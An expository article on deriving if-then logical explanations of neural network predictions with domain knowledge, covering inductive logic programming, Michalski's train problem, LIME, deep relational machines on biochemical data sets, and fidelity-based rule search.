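# Logical explanations of neural network predictions using domain knowledge

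## What a logical explanation is and where domain knowledge enters

A logical explanation of a neural network's prediction is an if-then rule from which the prediction follows. The rule uses terms from the field the network is applied to, such as ring structures and functional groups in chemistry. Researchers build such rules because the network itself provides no comparable explanation. It computes its answer from an input through layers of weighted sums, and the weights are not labeled.

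A chemist who learns only that a network classes a new molecule as toxic cannot tell whether the network has picked up a structure that toxicologists already suspect or an accident of the data, or which part of the molecule to change. A rule in chemical terms would give the chemist something to check. Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2019), in *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, give such a rule for a compound from a set of cancer tests. Their network took in 2,196 true-or-false features of each molecule, 397 of which were true of this compound, but the rule uses only five. One of the five is true when a molecule both has a six-membered, non-aromatic ring containing an atom other than carbon and tested positive in the Ames test, a bacterial screen for mutations. A domain expert who saw the rule correctly identified the compound's class.

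### Rules about trains

The standard toy problem in this field is to find a simple rule that tells eastbound trains from westbound ones. Ryszard Michalski posed it in the 1970s with five drawings of each. Ten trains are too few to train a network, so later experiments use larger generated sets, such as the 1,000 trains in *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors* (2022). Turney's *Low Size-Complexity Inductive Logic Programming* describes the first eastbound train car by car. It has four rectangular cars: a short one carrying a circle, a long one carrying a hexagon, a short one carrying a triangle, and a long one carrying three rectangles. Only the third has a roof, which is peaked.

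One rule that sorts all ten trains is:

Class(x, East) ← Has_Car(x, y), Short(y), Closed(y)

In words, train x is eastbound if it has a car y that is short and closed. This kind of rule is called a clause. The part left of the arrow is its head, and the part right of the arrow is its body. The head holds whenever every condition in the body holds. Because x and y can stand for any train and any car, the same clause works for trains of any length.

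The clause can classify a train only with background knowledge, which consists of facts about the train and definitions of the words in the clause's body. For the first train, the facts include a short third car with a peaked roof, and a definition adds that a car with a roof is closed. If x is the first train and y is its third car, every condition in the body holds, so the train must be eastbound. The background knowledge and the clause together *entail* that conclusion, meaning that it must be true whenever they are.

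Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that reverses this deduction, inferring clauses from conclusions. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes a learner that receives background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples, and searches for a hypothesis, which is a set of clauses. The hypothesis is complete if, with the background knowledge, it entails every positive example, and consistent if it entails no negative one. The short-closed-car rule is both. Without the word "closed", the rule would still be complete, since any train with a short closed car has a short car, but a single westbound train with a short car would make it inconsistent. Real data contain errors, so most systems score hypotheses instead of requiring them to be complete and consistent. In Aleph, a widely used system, the default score is the number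 of positive examples entailed minus the number of negative ones. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) still lists sensitivity to noise and the enormous number of candidate hypotheses among the main weaknesses of ILP.

Scientists adopted ILP early because they could read its output. In 1992, a system called Golem used measured drug activity to learn rules that rank one drug above another by properties such as the flexibility of the chemical groups attached at numbered positions. Explaining a neural network uses the same methods, but the labels come from the network instead of laboratory measurements.

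### A definition that lets in too much

Srinivasan and colleagues define a logical explanation in just these terms. Let e be the statement Class(a, c), "instance a has class c", and let B be the background knowledge. A logical explanation for e is a set of clauses H such that

B ∪ H ⊨ e

which reads "B together with H entails e". The idea has a long history in the philosophy of science. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, start from the deductive-nomological model, on which one explains a fact by deducing it from laws and premises.

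The definition is very weak. Suppose the vocabulary contains three features that are true of the first train: it has a short car, a closed car, and a long car. Any non-empty selection of these features can form the body of a clause, and all seven resulting clauses meet the definition, including "a train with a long car is eastbound". For the molecule with 397 true features, the same method gives 2³⁹⁷ − 1 explanations, a number with 120 digits. Even the bare statement that the train is eastbound qualifies if H includes it, since every statement entails itself.

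The definition also makes no reference to the network. If West replaces East in the head of any of the seven clauses, the result still counts as a logical explanation of why the first train is westbound, even though it isn't. Zhang and colleagues list four conditions on a hypothesis in standard ILP, including that the background knowledge must not already entail the positive examples and that the hypothesis must not conflict with the negative ones. The general definition keeps only the condition that the positive example must follow. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore add local consistency, which requires the rule to agree with the network on similar examples.

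Rules that agree on a sample of examples can disagree on new ones, as a 1994 contest called the East-West Challenge showed. A hidden rule, "Theory X", had sorted 20 trains, and contestants had to find the shortest program that reproduced the sorting. Thirty-nine entries passed the organisers' checks. Turney reports that the seven best agreed with Theory X on between 47% and 90% of 100 new trains. The winning program was shorter than Theory X and agreed with it on 80%. Anyone who explains a network from a sample of its answers faces the same problem, because many rules fit the sample and the shortest need not be the one that produced it.

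### The whole network or a single case

An obvious remedy is to require the explanation to agree with the network on every input. In the 1990s, researchers tried this in two ways, one exact and one approximate.

Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, proved that rules hold for a network. His method gives each unit a range within which its activation must lie. To test a rule of the form "if the inputs lie in this box, the class is C", it assumes that some input in the box gets another class, then uses linear programming to tighten the ranges layer by layer, forwards and backwards. If the ranges contradict one another, no such input exists, and the rule holds at every point in the box. Thrun tried this on a network with five hidden units that had learned how the joint angles of a robot arm determine the position of its tip. The rules had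 to separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. Some rules were general. For example, if the second joint is at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3, the arm is safe whatever the other joints do. That rule covers 17.1% of all configurations, but the first ten rules together covered only 30.2%, the first thousand 61.6%, and ten thousand 84.4%. The boundary between safe and unsafe is curved, so no finite number of boxes fills the space next to it, and Thrun concluded that "neural networks are their own best description".

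The approximate approach gives up proof. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated rule extraction as a learning problem in which the learner can query the network. Their later algorithm TREPAN, presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, grows one decision tree for the whole network. Ordinary tree learners run short of examples towards the bottom of the tree, but TREPAN can generate new inputs that resemble the training data and have the network label them. With at most 15 internal nodes, the trees gave the same answer as their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of unseen examples across four data sets. That is good agreement for trees small enough to read quickly. But on the worst of the four, a set of DNA sequences, tree and network disagreed on about one example in seven, and the tree does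 not show which ones. Craven and Shavlik warned that in some domains a close match may require a very large tree.

So an exact translation can be as hard to read as the network, and simplifying it enough to read can make it inaccurate. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that modern networks, with many more layers and inputs, make both problems worse, and theoretical results support them on the size of explanations. According to *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), the complexity an explanation needs to approximate a model everywhere grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Near a single input, it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the model's steepest rate of change to the tolerated error. Strict whole-model explanations also often list nearly all the features, because they may omit one only if it is redundant for every input, as *Unifying Formal Explanations*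 (2026) points out.

Local explanations are not always easier to compute than global ones, though. The same paper shows that when an explanation need only hold with high probability, finding a minimal one for a single case is NP-hard (no efficient method is known) even when the model is a decision tree, while finding one for the whole model takes polynomial time. Strict local explanations can also be long. According to *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of feature values that guarantee a prediction, are frequently too large to be practical.

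### LIME

The method that made local explanation popular is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any black box, that is, any model one consults only through its inputs and outputs. For a text classifier it works as follows. LIME lists the words in the document, makes thousands of variants by deleting words at random, and asks the model to classify each variant. It gives each variant z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original x, namely exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. It then fits a linear model to the black box's answers, with the nearby variants counting most, and allows that model no more than K words. In general form, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

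L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, π the weighting by distance, L the weighted squared disagreement between f and g, and Ω a penalty for complexity. The fitted model g is a surrogate: a readable stand-in trained on the black box's outputs rather than on the truth.

If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, an explanation might list "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. Such a list can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a data set in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. Accuracy figures would not reveal that a model relied on the ID number, but an explanation would list it.

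They also acknowledged cases where LIME fails. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of image patches can express the reason. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no linear surrogate will fit it. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) shows that the surrogate's prediction can differ from the model's even on the case it explains. In its example, which uses a model made of many small decision trees, the surrogate fitted poorly for one high prediction and gave the largest contribution to a feature that was pure noise.

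LIME's linear surrogate gives the user a list of weights, not a rule. *FAT Forensics* (2019), which describes a software toolbox, replaces the surrogate with a small decision tree, which gives conditions on feature values. Srinivasan and colleagues go further and use clauses, whose conditions can be about the parts of a molecule and how they connect.

### Four jobs for domain knowledge

The most basic use of domain knowledge is to supply the vocabulary for explanations. Clauses about molecules take expertise to define, unlike the words and image patches that LIME uses. The chemical background knowledge of Srinivasan and colleagues defines concepts such as alcohols, ketones, nitro groups and aromatic rings, none of them tailored to the prediction tasks. An explanation cannot express anything the vocabulary leaves out, and the trains show how easily this can happen. "Has a short car" and "has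 a closed car" are both true of a train with a short open car and a long closed one, so a vocabulary with only these two features cannot express the rule that a single car is both short and closed. Srinivasan and colleagues loosen that rule when they split it into the two features in their first example. Turney avoided this problem by adding a feature for every pair of properties that one car might combine, 378 in all.

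Domain knowledge can also be used to rank explanations that fit equally well. For the cancer data, the domain expert Ross King, of the University of Manchester, placed facts about single atoms and bonds at the bottom of a four-step scale and the outcomes of genetic tests at the top. If two rules match the network's predictions equally often, this ranking favours the one about genetic test results.

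Domain knowledge can also exclude impossible inputs. Liu and Lorini give the example of a constraint that no applicant is both male and pregnant. Under this constraint, a rule that fails only for pregnant men holds for every possible applicant. Constraints also matter for the random variants LIME generates, because deleting features from a description of a molecule may leave something that isn't a molecule. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by using real compounds from the training data as neighbours.

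Finally, researchers can use domain knowledge to name what happens inside the network. They search an ontology, a formal description of a domain's concepts and their relations, for a concept that matches the inputs to which a hidden neuron responds. Thrun wrote that in networks that spread information over many units, individual hidden units typically do not stand for clear logical entities, which is why he analysed the network as a whole. Researchers have to test whether a given neuron matches a concept.

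### Scope and cause

The rules these methods produce can be compared by the inputs on which they are guaranteed to agree with the network. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) requires both global and local explanations to have low error within a region, which still allows exceptions. The region for a global explanation is all the inputs on which people mean to use the model, and the region for a local explanation is a ball of chosen radius around one case. Thrun's rules allow no exceptions inside their boxes, while a LIME surrogate has no guarantee for any input.

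The other question is whether the rule names a cause of the prediction. A rule might match the network's predictions on every neighbouring molecule only because the ring it mentions always occurs alongside another group, and the predictions depend on that group. Removing the ring but leaving the group would then not change the prediction. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that causality plays no explicit part in their explanations, and that including it would require running the network on molecules altered for the purpose.

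## Turning domain knowledge into inputs for a neural network

A standard neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, and each input must mean the same thing for every example. Trains and molecules don't fit this format because trains differ in how many cars they have, and molecules differ in how many atoms they have and how those atoms connect. Propositionalization converts such data into a table that a network can learn from, with a row for each example and a column for each feature. The idea goes back at least to LINUS, a learning system from 1991. *Neural RELAGGS* (2022) contrasts propositionalization with ILP, which builds clauses gradually as it searches. Propositionalization instead generates all features of a certain kind, for example all those up to some length, and a later learner selects the ones that matter.

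### From relations to zeros and ones

The starting point is a set of background relations, such as Has_Car, Long and Closed. A conjunction of them defines a relational feature, which Srinivasan and colleagues write as a clause:

F(x) ← Has_Car(x, y), Long(y), Closed(y)

This has the same form as the rule for eastbound trains, but the head names a property of the train instead of its class. To evaluate the feature for one train, a logic program searches for a car y that meets every condition. The feature is 1 if the program finds such a car. Otherwise it is 0, because the program treats anything it cannot derive as false.

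The value is 0 for Michalski's first eastbound train, since its only closed car is short. If this feature comes last in a list of four, after "has a short car", "has a closed car" and "has a long car", the train becomes the vector (1, 1, 1, 0). The network receives only this vector, which omits the loads, the number of cars and their order, so it cannot distinguish this train from any other with the same four values.

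The lack of a feature for a single car that is both short and closed therefore limits the network as well as the explanation. *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors* gives an example in which an eastbound and a westbound train each have a short car and a closed car. The features "has a short car" and "has a closed car" represent both trains as (1, 1), so a network cannot learn to tell them apart. Only the eastbound train has a car that is both short and closed, so adding a feature for such a car gives (1, 1, 1) for the eastbound train and (1, 1, 0) for the westbound one.

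Molecules are encoded the same way, but with more layers of definition. The raw data list the atoms and the bonds between them. *Incorporating Symbolic Domain Knowledge into Graph Neural Networks* (Dash, Srinivasan and Vig, 2020) defines a benzene ring as an aromatic cycle of six atoms. Further definitions build on the rings. Two structures are fused if they share an atom, and connected if they share no atoms but are joined by a bond. A simple vector could have four features, in this order: "has a benzene ring", "has two fused benzene rings", "has two connected benzene rings" and "has a methyl group". Naphthalene consists of two benzene rings that share a side, so its vector is (1, 1, 0, 0). Biphenyl's vector is (1, 0, 1, 0) because a bond joins its two rings.

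The first feature is 1 for both compounds, and would be 1 for a molecule with only one ring, because features of this kind record whether something is present, not how many there are. *Neural RELAGGS* also describes aggregate features, which can summarise a set of values, but the networks in this section use true-or-false features.

### Which features are allowed

Nothing so far prevents a feature such as "the train is closed", which applies a property of cars to a train. ILP systems exclude these with a mode language, a set of declarations stating how each relation may appear in a clause. For the trains, the declarations include:

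has_car(+train, −car), short(+car), closed(+car)

A plus sign marks an argument that must occur earlier in the clause, and a minus sign marks one that may be new. A clause about train x can thus use has_car to introduce a car y, and only then add that y is short or closed. The # sign marks a constant, such as a chemical element.

The declarations also make it possible to limit how many steps a clause can extend from the thing it describes. *Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge into GNNs using Mode-Directed Inverse Entailment* (Dash, Srinivasan and Baskar, 2021) illustrates this with a family. Henry is Jane's father, and Jane is the mother of John and Alice. Starting from Henry, Jane is at depth 1 and her children are at depth 2. With a depth limit of 1, the system can list that Henry is Jane's father but nothing about her children, so it cannot express that Henry is a grandfather. A low limit keeps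 the clauses short but leaves out relations like this one.

### From selected to random features

Even with these limits, there are usually far too many possible features to list. Lodhi's deep relational machine (DRM), introduced in 2013, dealt with this by using an ILP engine to select features before the network learned from them. Srinivasan and colleagues considered the results good but the evidence limited, and their table has figures for Lodhi's version on only two data sets.

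They replaced the engine with random sampling, as the 2018 preprint of their study describes. In the trains problem, the program picks a training example at random, say the first eastbound train. It then builds the most specific clause for that train, which lists everything the background knowledge implies about it within the mode language and the depth limit. The program randomly selects conditions from this list, perhaps that the train has a car and that this car is short and closed. The selection becomes a feature unless it repeats an earlier one. The program makes up to 10,000 draws without checking whether any feature helps to predict the class, which is determined later by the weights the network learns in training.

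Every feature starts from a real example, so at least one training example must satisfy it, and a contradictory feature, such as a car that is both open and closed, can never appear. Srinivasan and colleagues reject a new clause as a repeat if it has the same length as an earlier one and each can be turned into the other by substituting variables. "Closed and short" is then a repeat of "short and closed". They acknowledge that this test is an approximation that can miss redundancy, as it does for one of the five features in their cancer example. That feature requires a carbon atom of a certain type with a charge of at least −0.111, and then a carbon atom of the same type with the same charge. Nothing requires the two atoms to be different, so the second condition is redundant. The test cannot detect that a shorter clause means the same, because it compares only clauses of equal length.

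### Seven biochemical data sets

Srinivasan and colleagues trained DRMs on seven data sets that ILP researchers had used for years, with a few hundred to a few thousand examples each. Three contain molecules of varied structure and concern mutations (Mut188), cancer (Canc330) and toxicity (DssTox). Their background knowledge is general chemistry, such as rings and functional groups. The other four, Amine, Choline, Scop and Toxic, come from comparisons of Alzheimer's drugs. Those drugs share a template and differ in the chemical groups attached to it, so the relations describe and compare properties of the groups such as size and polarity.

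The networks had three or four small hidden layers, averaging 6 to 15 units each, but between about 200 and 7,100 inputs. For Mut188, which has only 188 molecules, the first layer had over 100,000 weights. A network with that many weights could easily memorise its training data, so the accuracy figures come from molecules held out of training, in ten rounds with a different tenth held out each time.

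| Data set | DRM inputs (approx.) | ILP with tuned settings | Statistical model on relational features | DRM, Srinivasan and colleagues | Graph network, Dash and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mut188 | 7,100 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Canc330 | 5,400 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| DssTox | 200 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Amine | 2,200 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Choline | 2,500 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
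| Scop | 2,400 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Toxic | 2,300 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The DRM was more accurate than both earlier methods on six of the seven data sets. The exception is DssTox, which also had by far the fewest features. Across all seven, the DRM's advantage over each earlier method is statistically significant, but its lead of 0.03 on Mut188 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.06. Its lead of 0.15 over ILP on Scop is well above the standard deviation. On Canc330, which is known to be noisy, the DRM was still wrong about almost one compound in three, so a rule that closely matches its predictions will repeat most of those errors.

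Srinivasan and colleagues point out that these results do not show the relational features were necessary. They did not test a deep network without them, and saw no obvious way to settle the question because no more data were available for these problems.

### Graph networks with the same kind of knowledge

Later experiments on other data came closer to an answer. They used graph neural networks, which take a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Such a network keeps a list of numbers for each atom, repeatedly updates it using the lists of neighbouring atoms, then combines all the lists into one for the whole molecule. Because the network can learn from atoms and bonds alone, researchers can compare it with and without domain knowledge.

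Two studies by Dash and colleagues turned domain knowledge into inputs for graph neural networks. They used 73 data sets from the US National Cancer Institute, with over 220,000 examples in all, that record whether compounds slow the growth of cancer cells. The 2020 study labelled each atom with the rings and groups it belongs to. The labels raised accuracy on 43 to 54 of the 73 data sets, depending on which of five network designs the study used. This method loses some information, since an atom shared by both rings of naphthalene gets the label "benzene" only once. The 2021 study gave every ring its own node in the graph. That version beat the plain networks on 59 to 63 data sets, raising accuracy by 5 to 8%, and beat the labelled version on at least 52.

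In their 2020 study, Dash and colleagues also tested whether networks given the basic relations can learn useful combinations of them. They used an ILP system to construct 1,000 further relations from the basic ones and added these to the labels. Accuracy rose again on 51 to 55 data sets, which suggests that the networks had not learned equivalent combinations on their own. This supports giving a DRM ready-made conjunctions as well as a list of the rings and groups present.

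It is less clear whether graph networks are more accurate than DRMs. In the 2021 study, they did better on 41 to 51 of the 73 data sets and worse on 16 to 29. But the DRM in that comparison used only simple features, which recorded whether each relation was present, and Dash and colleagues warn that sampling more complex features can make a DRM significantly better. Results on the seven older data sets partly support this. A DRM with sampled features was more accurate than the graph network on all of them but DssTox, although the figures come from separate studies.

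The two designs differ more sharply in their usefulness for explanation. The graph network reduces each molecule to between 16 and 256 numbers, none of which has a defined meaning. The DRM on the same data had about 1,400 inputs, each representing a stated chemical fact. Dash and colleagues left explanations in chemical terms for future work.

### A shared vocabulary and its gaps

An image classifier takes pixels as input, so LIME needs a second representation, image patches, to explain its predictions. Explaining a DRM doesn't require one, because an input of 1 means that a known conjunction of relations is true of the molecule, and a clause can use that same feature as a condition. Readers can replace the feature's name with its definition to see what it means. This works for any black box with inputs of this kind, not only neural networks.

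The shared vocabulary covers only the inputs. The hidden layers of a DRM compute weighted sums of features, as in any other network, and these sums have no definitions. A later design, the compositional relational machine, gives every node a definition. Even a defined feature can be hard to understand. Another of the five features in the cancer example is true if the molecule has a hydrogen atom of type 3 with a charge of at least 0.115, which few chemists would use as an explanation.

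Gaps in the background knowledge carry over to the explanations. In the 2020 study, Dash and colleagues defined rings as having at most eight atoms to save computing time, so no clause built on those definitions can identify a twelve-membered ring as a ring. A graph network receives all the atoms and might still learn to recognise large rings, in which case the clause would leave out something the network uses. A DRM receives only the features, so it cannot recognise large rings either. It may rely on other features that tend to occur with them, and a clause that lists those features could describe the network correctly but not the underlying chemistry.

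Random sampling adds further gaps, because a conjunction that the background knowledge could express may never come up in 10,000 draws. Choosing features by hand is not reliable either. *Composition of Relational Features* describes a 1979 study in which Quinlan devised 25 features for a chess endgame, found that the models grew more and more complex, and concluded that a chess expert could probably have chosen better features. A domain expert who notices a gap in a DRM's vocabulary can add the missing definition, but the network must then be retrained on the new features, and the resulting rule will explain the retrained network rather than the original.

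## Fitting a rule to the network's behaviour near one case

A deep relational machine and a clause can share the same features, so the remaining problem is choosing which features to put in the clause. The general definition of a logical explanation does not narrow the choice, since any selection of the features that are true of the example satisfies it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore compare each candidate rule with the network's predictions on similar examples.

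### Neighbours and local consistency

Let a be the example to explain, FV(a) its feature vector, N the network, and c the class that N gives to a. The neighbourhood of a contains every example whose vector lies within a chosen distance ε of a's vector:

Nbd(a) = {x : Dist(FV(a), FV(x)) ≤ ε}

In the experiments, Srinivasan and colleagues measured distance as the number of features on which two vectors differ. They avoided straight-line distance because it works badly in spaces with very many dimensions.

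The network's predictions divide the neighbourhood into two sets. E⁺(a) contains the neighbours that the network puts in class c, and E⁻(a) contains the neighbours that it puts in any other class. The true classes play no part. A set of clauses H is a locally consistent explanation if, with the background knowledge B, it meets two conditions:

B ∪ H ⊨ Class(b, c) for every b in E⁺(a)

B ∪ H ⊭ Class(b, c) for every b in E⁻(a)

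The rule must assign class c to every neighbour that the network assigns to class c, and to no other neighbour. These are the ILP conditions of completeness and consistency, with the network's predictions in place of measured labels.

Srinivasan and colleagues illustrate the definition with two trains and three features: "has a short car", "has a closed car" and "has a long car". The first train, t1, has all three. Its only neighbour, t2, has a short car and a closed car but no long one, and the network predicts East for both. The longest clause for each train lists everything that is true of it:

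Class(t1, East) ← Short_Car(t1), Closed_Car(t1), Long_Car(t1)

Class(t2, East) ← Short_Car(t2), Closed_Car(t2)

The least general generalisation of two clauses is the most specific clause that covers both. Here it keeps the shared conditions and replaces the names of the trains with a variable:

Class(x, East) ← Short_Car(x), Closed_Car(x)

This clause is locally consistent. The shorter clause that mentions only the short car is too, because there is no westbound neighbour that it could wrongly cover.

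When E⁻ is not empty, a single clause may be unable to cover all of E⁺ and none of E⁻. A clause that covers all of E⁺ can only use features that every member of E⁺ has, and the least general generalisation already uses all of those. If it covers a member of E⁻, so does every other clause built from these features, because removing features from a clause never makes it cover fewer cases.

### Fidelity

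Because perfect agreement may be impossible, Srinivasan and colleagues score rules by fidelity, the share of neighbours on which the rule and the network agree:

Fidelity(H) = (|AgreePos(H)| + |AgreeNeg(H)|) / (|E⁺(a)| + |E⁻(a)|)

AgreePos(H) is the set of neighbours in E⁺ that the rule covers, and AgreeNeg(H) is the set of neighbours in E⁻ that it does not cover. All neighbours count equally, whereas LIME gives closer ones more weight.

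Suppose a neighbourhood contains six trains, all within a distance of 2 of the train to be explained. Three digits record whether each train has a short car, a closed car and a long car, in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The network predicts East for 111, 110, 111 and 101, and West for 100 and 011. The train to be explained is the first 111, and because it has all three features, a rule can use any of them.

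| Conditions for East | Agreement on the four trains predicted East | Agreement on the two trains predicted West | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 4 | 1 | 5/6 |
| closed | 3 | 1 | 4/6 |
| long | 3 | 1 | 4/6 |
| short, closed | 3 | 2 | 5/6 |
| short, long | 3 | 2 | 5/6 |
| closed, long | 2 | 1 | 3/6 |
| short, closed, long | 2 | 2 | 4/6 |

No conjunction reaches 1, because a short car is the only feature that all four eastbound trains share, and the westbound train 100 also has one.

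Three rules tie at a fidelity of 5/6, but their errors differ. "Short" wrongly covers the westbound train 100. "Short and closed" misses the eastbound train 101, and "short and long" misses 110. Fidelity counts these errors equally, but a user might not, because a rule that covers a westbound train misclassifies it as eastbound, while a rule that misses an eastbound train leaves it unclassified. Srinivasan and colleagues break such ties with an expert's ranking of the features.

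Two clauses together can match the network's predictions when a single clause cannot. For example, a rule that classifies a train as eastbound if it has a short car and a closed car, or a short car and a long car, matches the network on all six trains. The definition of local consistency allows such a set of clauses, but the search in the 2019 experiments considered only single conjunctions. Yao, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Confident Black-Box Predictions*, do use lists of rules joined by "or". They also point out that explanations based on yes-or-no predictions depend on the chosen threshold. A train that the network classifies as eastbound with 51% probability counts as much towards fidelity as one at 99%. Srinivasan and colleagues mention that fidelity can be weighted when the network outputs probabilities, but they report only the unweighted version.

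### Searching for the best rule

A program can check every rule when there are three features, but not when there are hundreds, and there is probably no efficient alternative. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) notes that finding the conjunction that best fits an arbitrary classifier is NP-hard, and that even approximating the best one is hard.

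Srinivasan and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps only the five best rules found so far and looks for improvements among their variants. The method is fast but can miss the best rule, for example when two conditions are useful together but neither looks promising alone. Koriche and colleagues instead cap the number of conditions and use a constraint solver, a program that searches systematically for the best solution within a set of constraints. Their rules had significantly fewer errors than those of Anchors, a widely used heuristic method from the inventors of LIME.

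### Results on the seven data sets

Srinivasan and colleagues tested their method on the same seven biochemical data sets and in the same ten rounds. They explained each network's predictions for the compounds held out of its training. A test compound's neighbours were the training compounds that differed from it in at most 5 features. In a second run, the limit was 10.

| Data set | Average number of neighbours (5 / 10 features) | Fidelity (5 / 10) | Average number of conditions (5 / 10) |
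|---|---|---|---|
| Mut188 | 5 / 20 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 1 / 2 |
| Canc330 | 3 / 27 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 1 / 3 |
| DssTox | 19 / 83 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 3 / 4 |
| Amine | 9 / 23 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 2 / 2 |
| Choline | 14 / 53 | 0.89 / 0.83 | 2 / 3 |
| Scop | 8 / 26 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 2 / 2 |
| Toxic | 12 / 42 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 2 / 3 |

Rules with one to four conditions matched the network's predictions on 83% to 99% of neighbours, which is high for networks with up to 7,100 inputs. Widening the neighbourhood lowered fidelity on every data set and lengthened the rules on five of the seven, as expected when a rule has more examples to match.

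High fidelity would mean little if the network gave nearly all neighbours the same class. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the high fidelity, because both classes are well represented in most of the data sets. At 5 features, the average ratio of positive to negative neighbours is between 0.43 and 0.77 on six of the seven data sets. These are averages over many neighbourhoods, so many individual neighbourhoods could still contain only one class. The argument fails for DssTox, where the ratio at 10 features is only 0.13. Giving every neighbour the more common class would match the network on roughly 88% of them, slightly more than the 85% that the rules achieved.

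### What 0.99 means on the cancer data

The fidelity of 0.99 on Canc330 is limited evidence because it comes from only about three neighbours per compound. A rule that disagreed with the network on half of all similar compounds would still match it on three randomly chosen ones one time in eight. Because the search picks the best of many rules, it could select such a rule by chance. The result for the wider neighbourhood is more informative, with the rules disagreeing with the network on about 2 of 27 neighbours.

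With so few neighbours, many different rules can also fit equally well. Suppose a compound has 397 true features, like the one in the cancer example, and three neighbours. Each neighbour differs from it in at most 5 features, so at most 15 features vary among them. At least 382 of the compound's true features are therefore also true of all three neighbours. If "has a benzene ring" is one of these, a chemist could add it to a rule or remove it without changing the rule's fidelity.

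The fidelity calculation doesn't use the true class, so high fidelity also doesn't show that the network misclassifies almost a third of these compounds.

A rule with a fidelity of 1 is therefore guaranteed to agree with the network only on the example being explained and the neighbours in the list. It may disagree on a new compound, even one that differs from the example in a single feature. If the fidelity is 0.9, the rule disagrees with the network on a tenth of the neighbours, and the rule does not show which ones.

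### Real neighbours or generated ones

More neighbours would make the test stricter, and LIME can produce as many as it needs by altering the example at random.

Relational features make this risky because they depend on one another. For naphthalene, "has a benzene ring" and "has two fused benzene rings" are both true. Switching off only the first feature describes an impossible molecule, with two fused benzene rings but no benzene ring. The network will still classify the vector, and a rule fitted to many such outputs could describe behaviour that never occurs in practice. Srinivasan and colleagues chose real compounds partly to avoid this problem. They also wanted every explanation to rest on data the network had been trained on, which they consider important in biology.

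That second reason has a drawback. If a network has memorised the classes of its training molecules, its answers for those molecules may poorly predict how it classifies new compounds of the same kind.

Fresh examples allow a stronger guarantee. Koriche and colleagues draw random examples from a fixed source, have the black box label them, and fit the rule to the results. They measure a rule by its precision error, the probability that an input gets a different class even though it satisfies the rule:

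ε(S) = P[f(z) ≠ f(x) | z_S = x_S]

Here f is the black box, x the example to explain, S the set of features in the rule, and z a random input that has the same values as x on those features. Koriche and colleagues prove that the average precision error is at most the rate at which the rule and the black box disagree over the whole source. Conjunctions are simple enough that a moderate sample is sufficient to estimate that rate. The result is a statistical guarantee for unseen inputs from the same source. It doesn't apply to neighbours from the training set, because training has already fitted the network to those examples.

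*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez) allows a sample made of training data, newly generated inputs, or both. A chemist could enlarge a molecule's neighbourhood with known compounds from outside the training set, which would avoid adding molecules that are impossible or that the network has memorised.

### Features that are absent

Srinivasan and colleagues build rules only from features that are true of the example, which keeps the search smaller. For the cancer compound, allowing conditions such as "has no nitro group" would add another 1,799 candidates. But the network's prediction sometimes depends on the absence of a feature.

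Train 100 from the earlier example has a short car, no closed car and no long car, and the network predicts West. The trains within a distance of 2 are the train itself and the four that the network classifies as eastbound. The rule can use only the short car as a feature, and all four eastbound trains also have one, so "short car, therefore West" has a fidelity of 1/5. The rule "a short car, no closed car and no long car, therefore West" would agree with the network on all five trains.

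Other methods do allow such conditions. Shakerin and Gupta (2018), in *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME*, use an ILP algorithm called FOLD, which learns clauses with exceptions. In their example, Tweety flies and the penguin Polly doesn't. FOLD first learns that birds fly, then finds that this wrongly covers Polly, and learns a further clause to describe the exception:

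Fly(x) ← Bird(x), not Abnormal(x)

Abnormal(x) ← Penguin(x)

The absence of a finding can matter in medicine too. When Shakerin and Gupta used LIME on a model that predicted heart disease for a patient, one of the three most important features was that a thallium test had not shown a particular defect, which counted as evidence that the patient was healthy.

### Rules that hold across a whole data set

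A rule fitted to a neighbourhood does not include the limits of that neighbourhood, so "A train with a short car is eastbound" reads like a statement about all trains. A reader can easily find a counterexample just outside the region where the method checked the rule. In *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019) consider this a serious fault in high-stakes decisions. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused credit because their credit history was shorter than ten years, even though it had granted credit to someone else with an equally short history.

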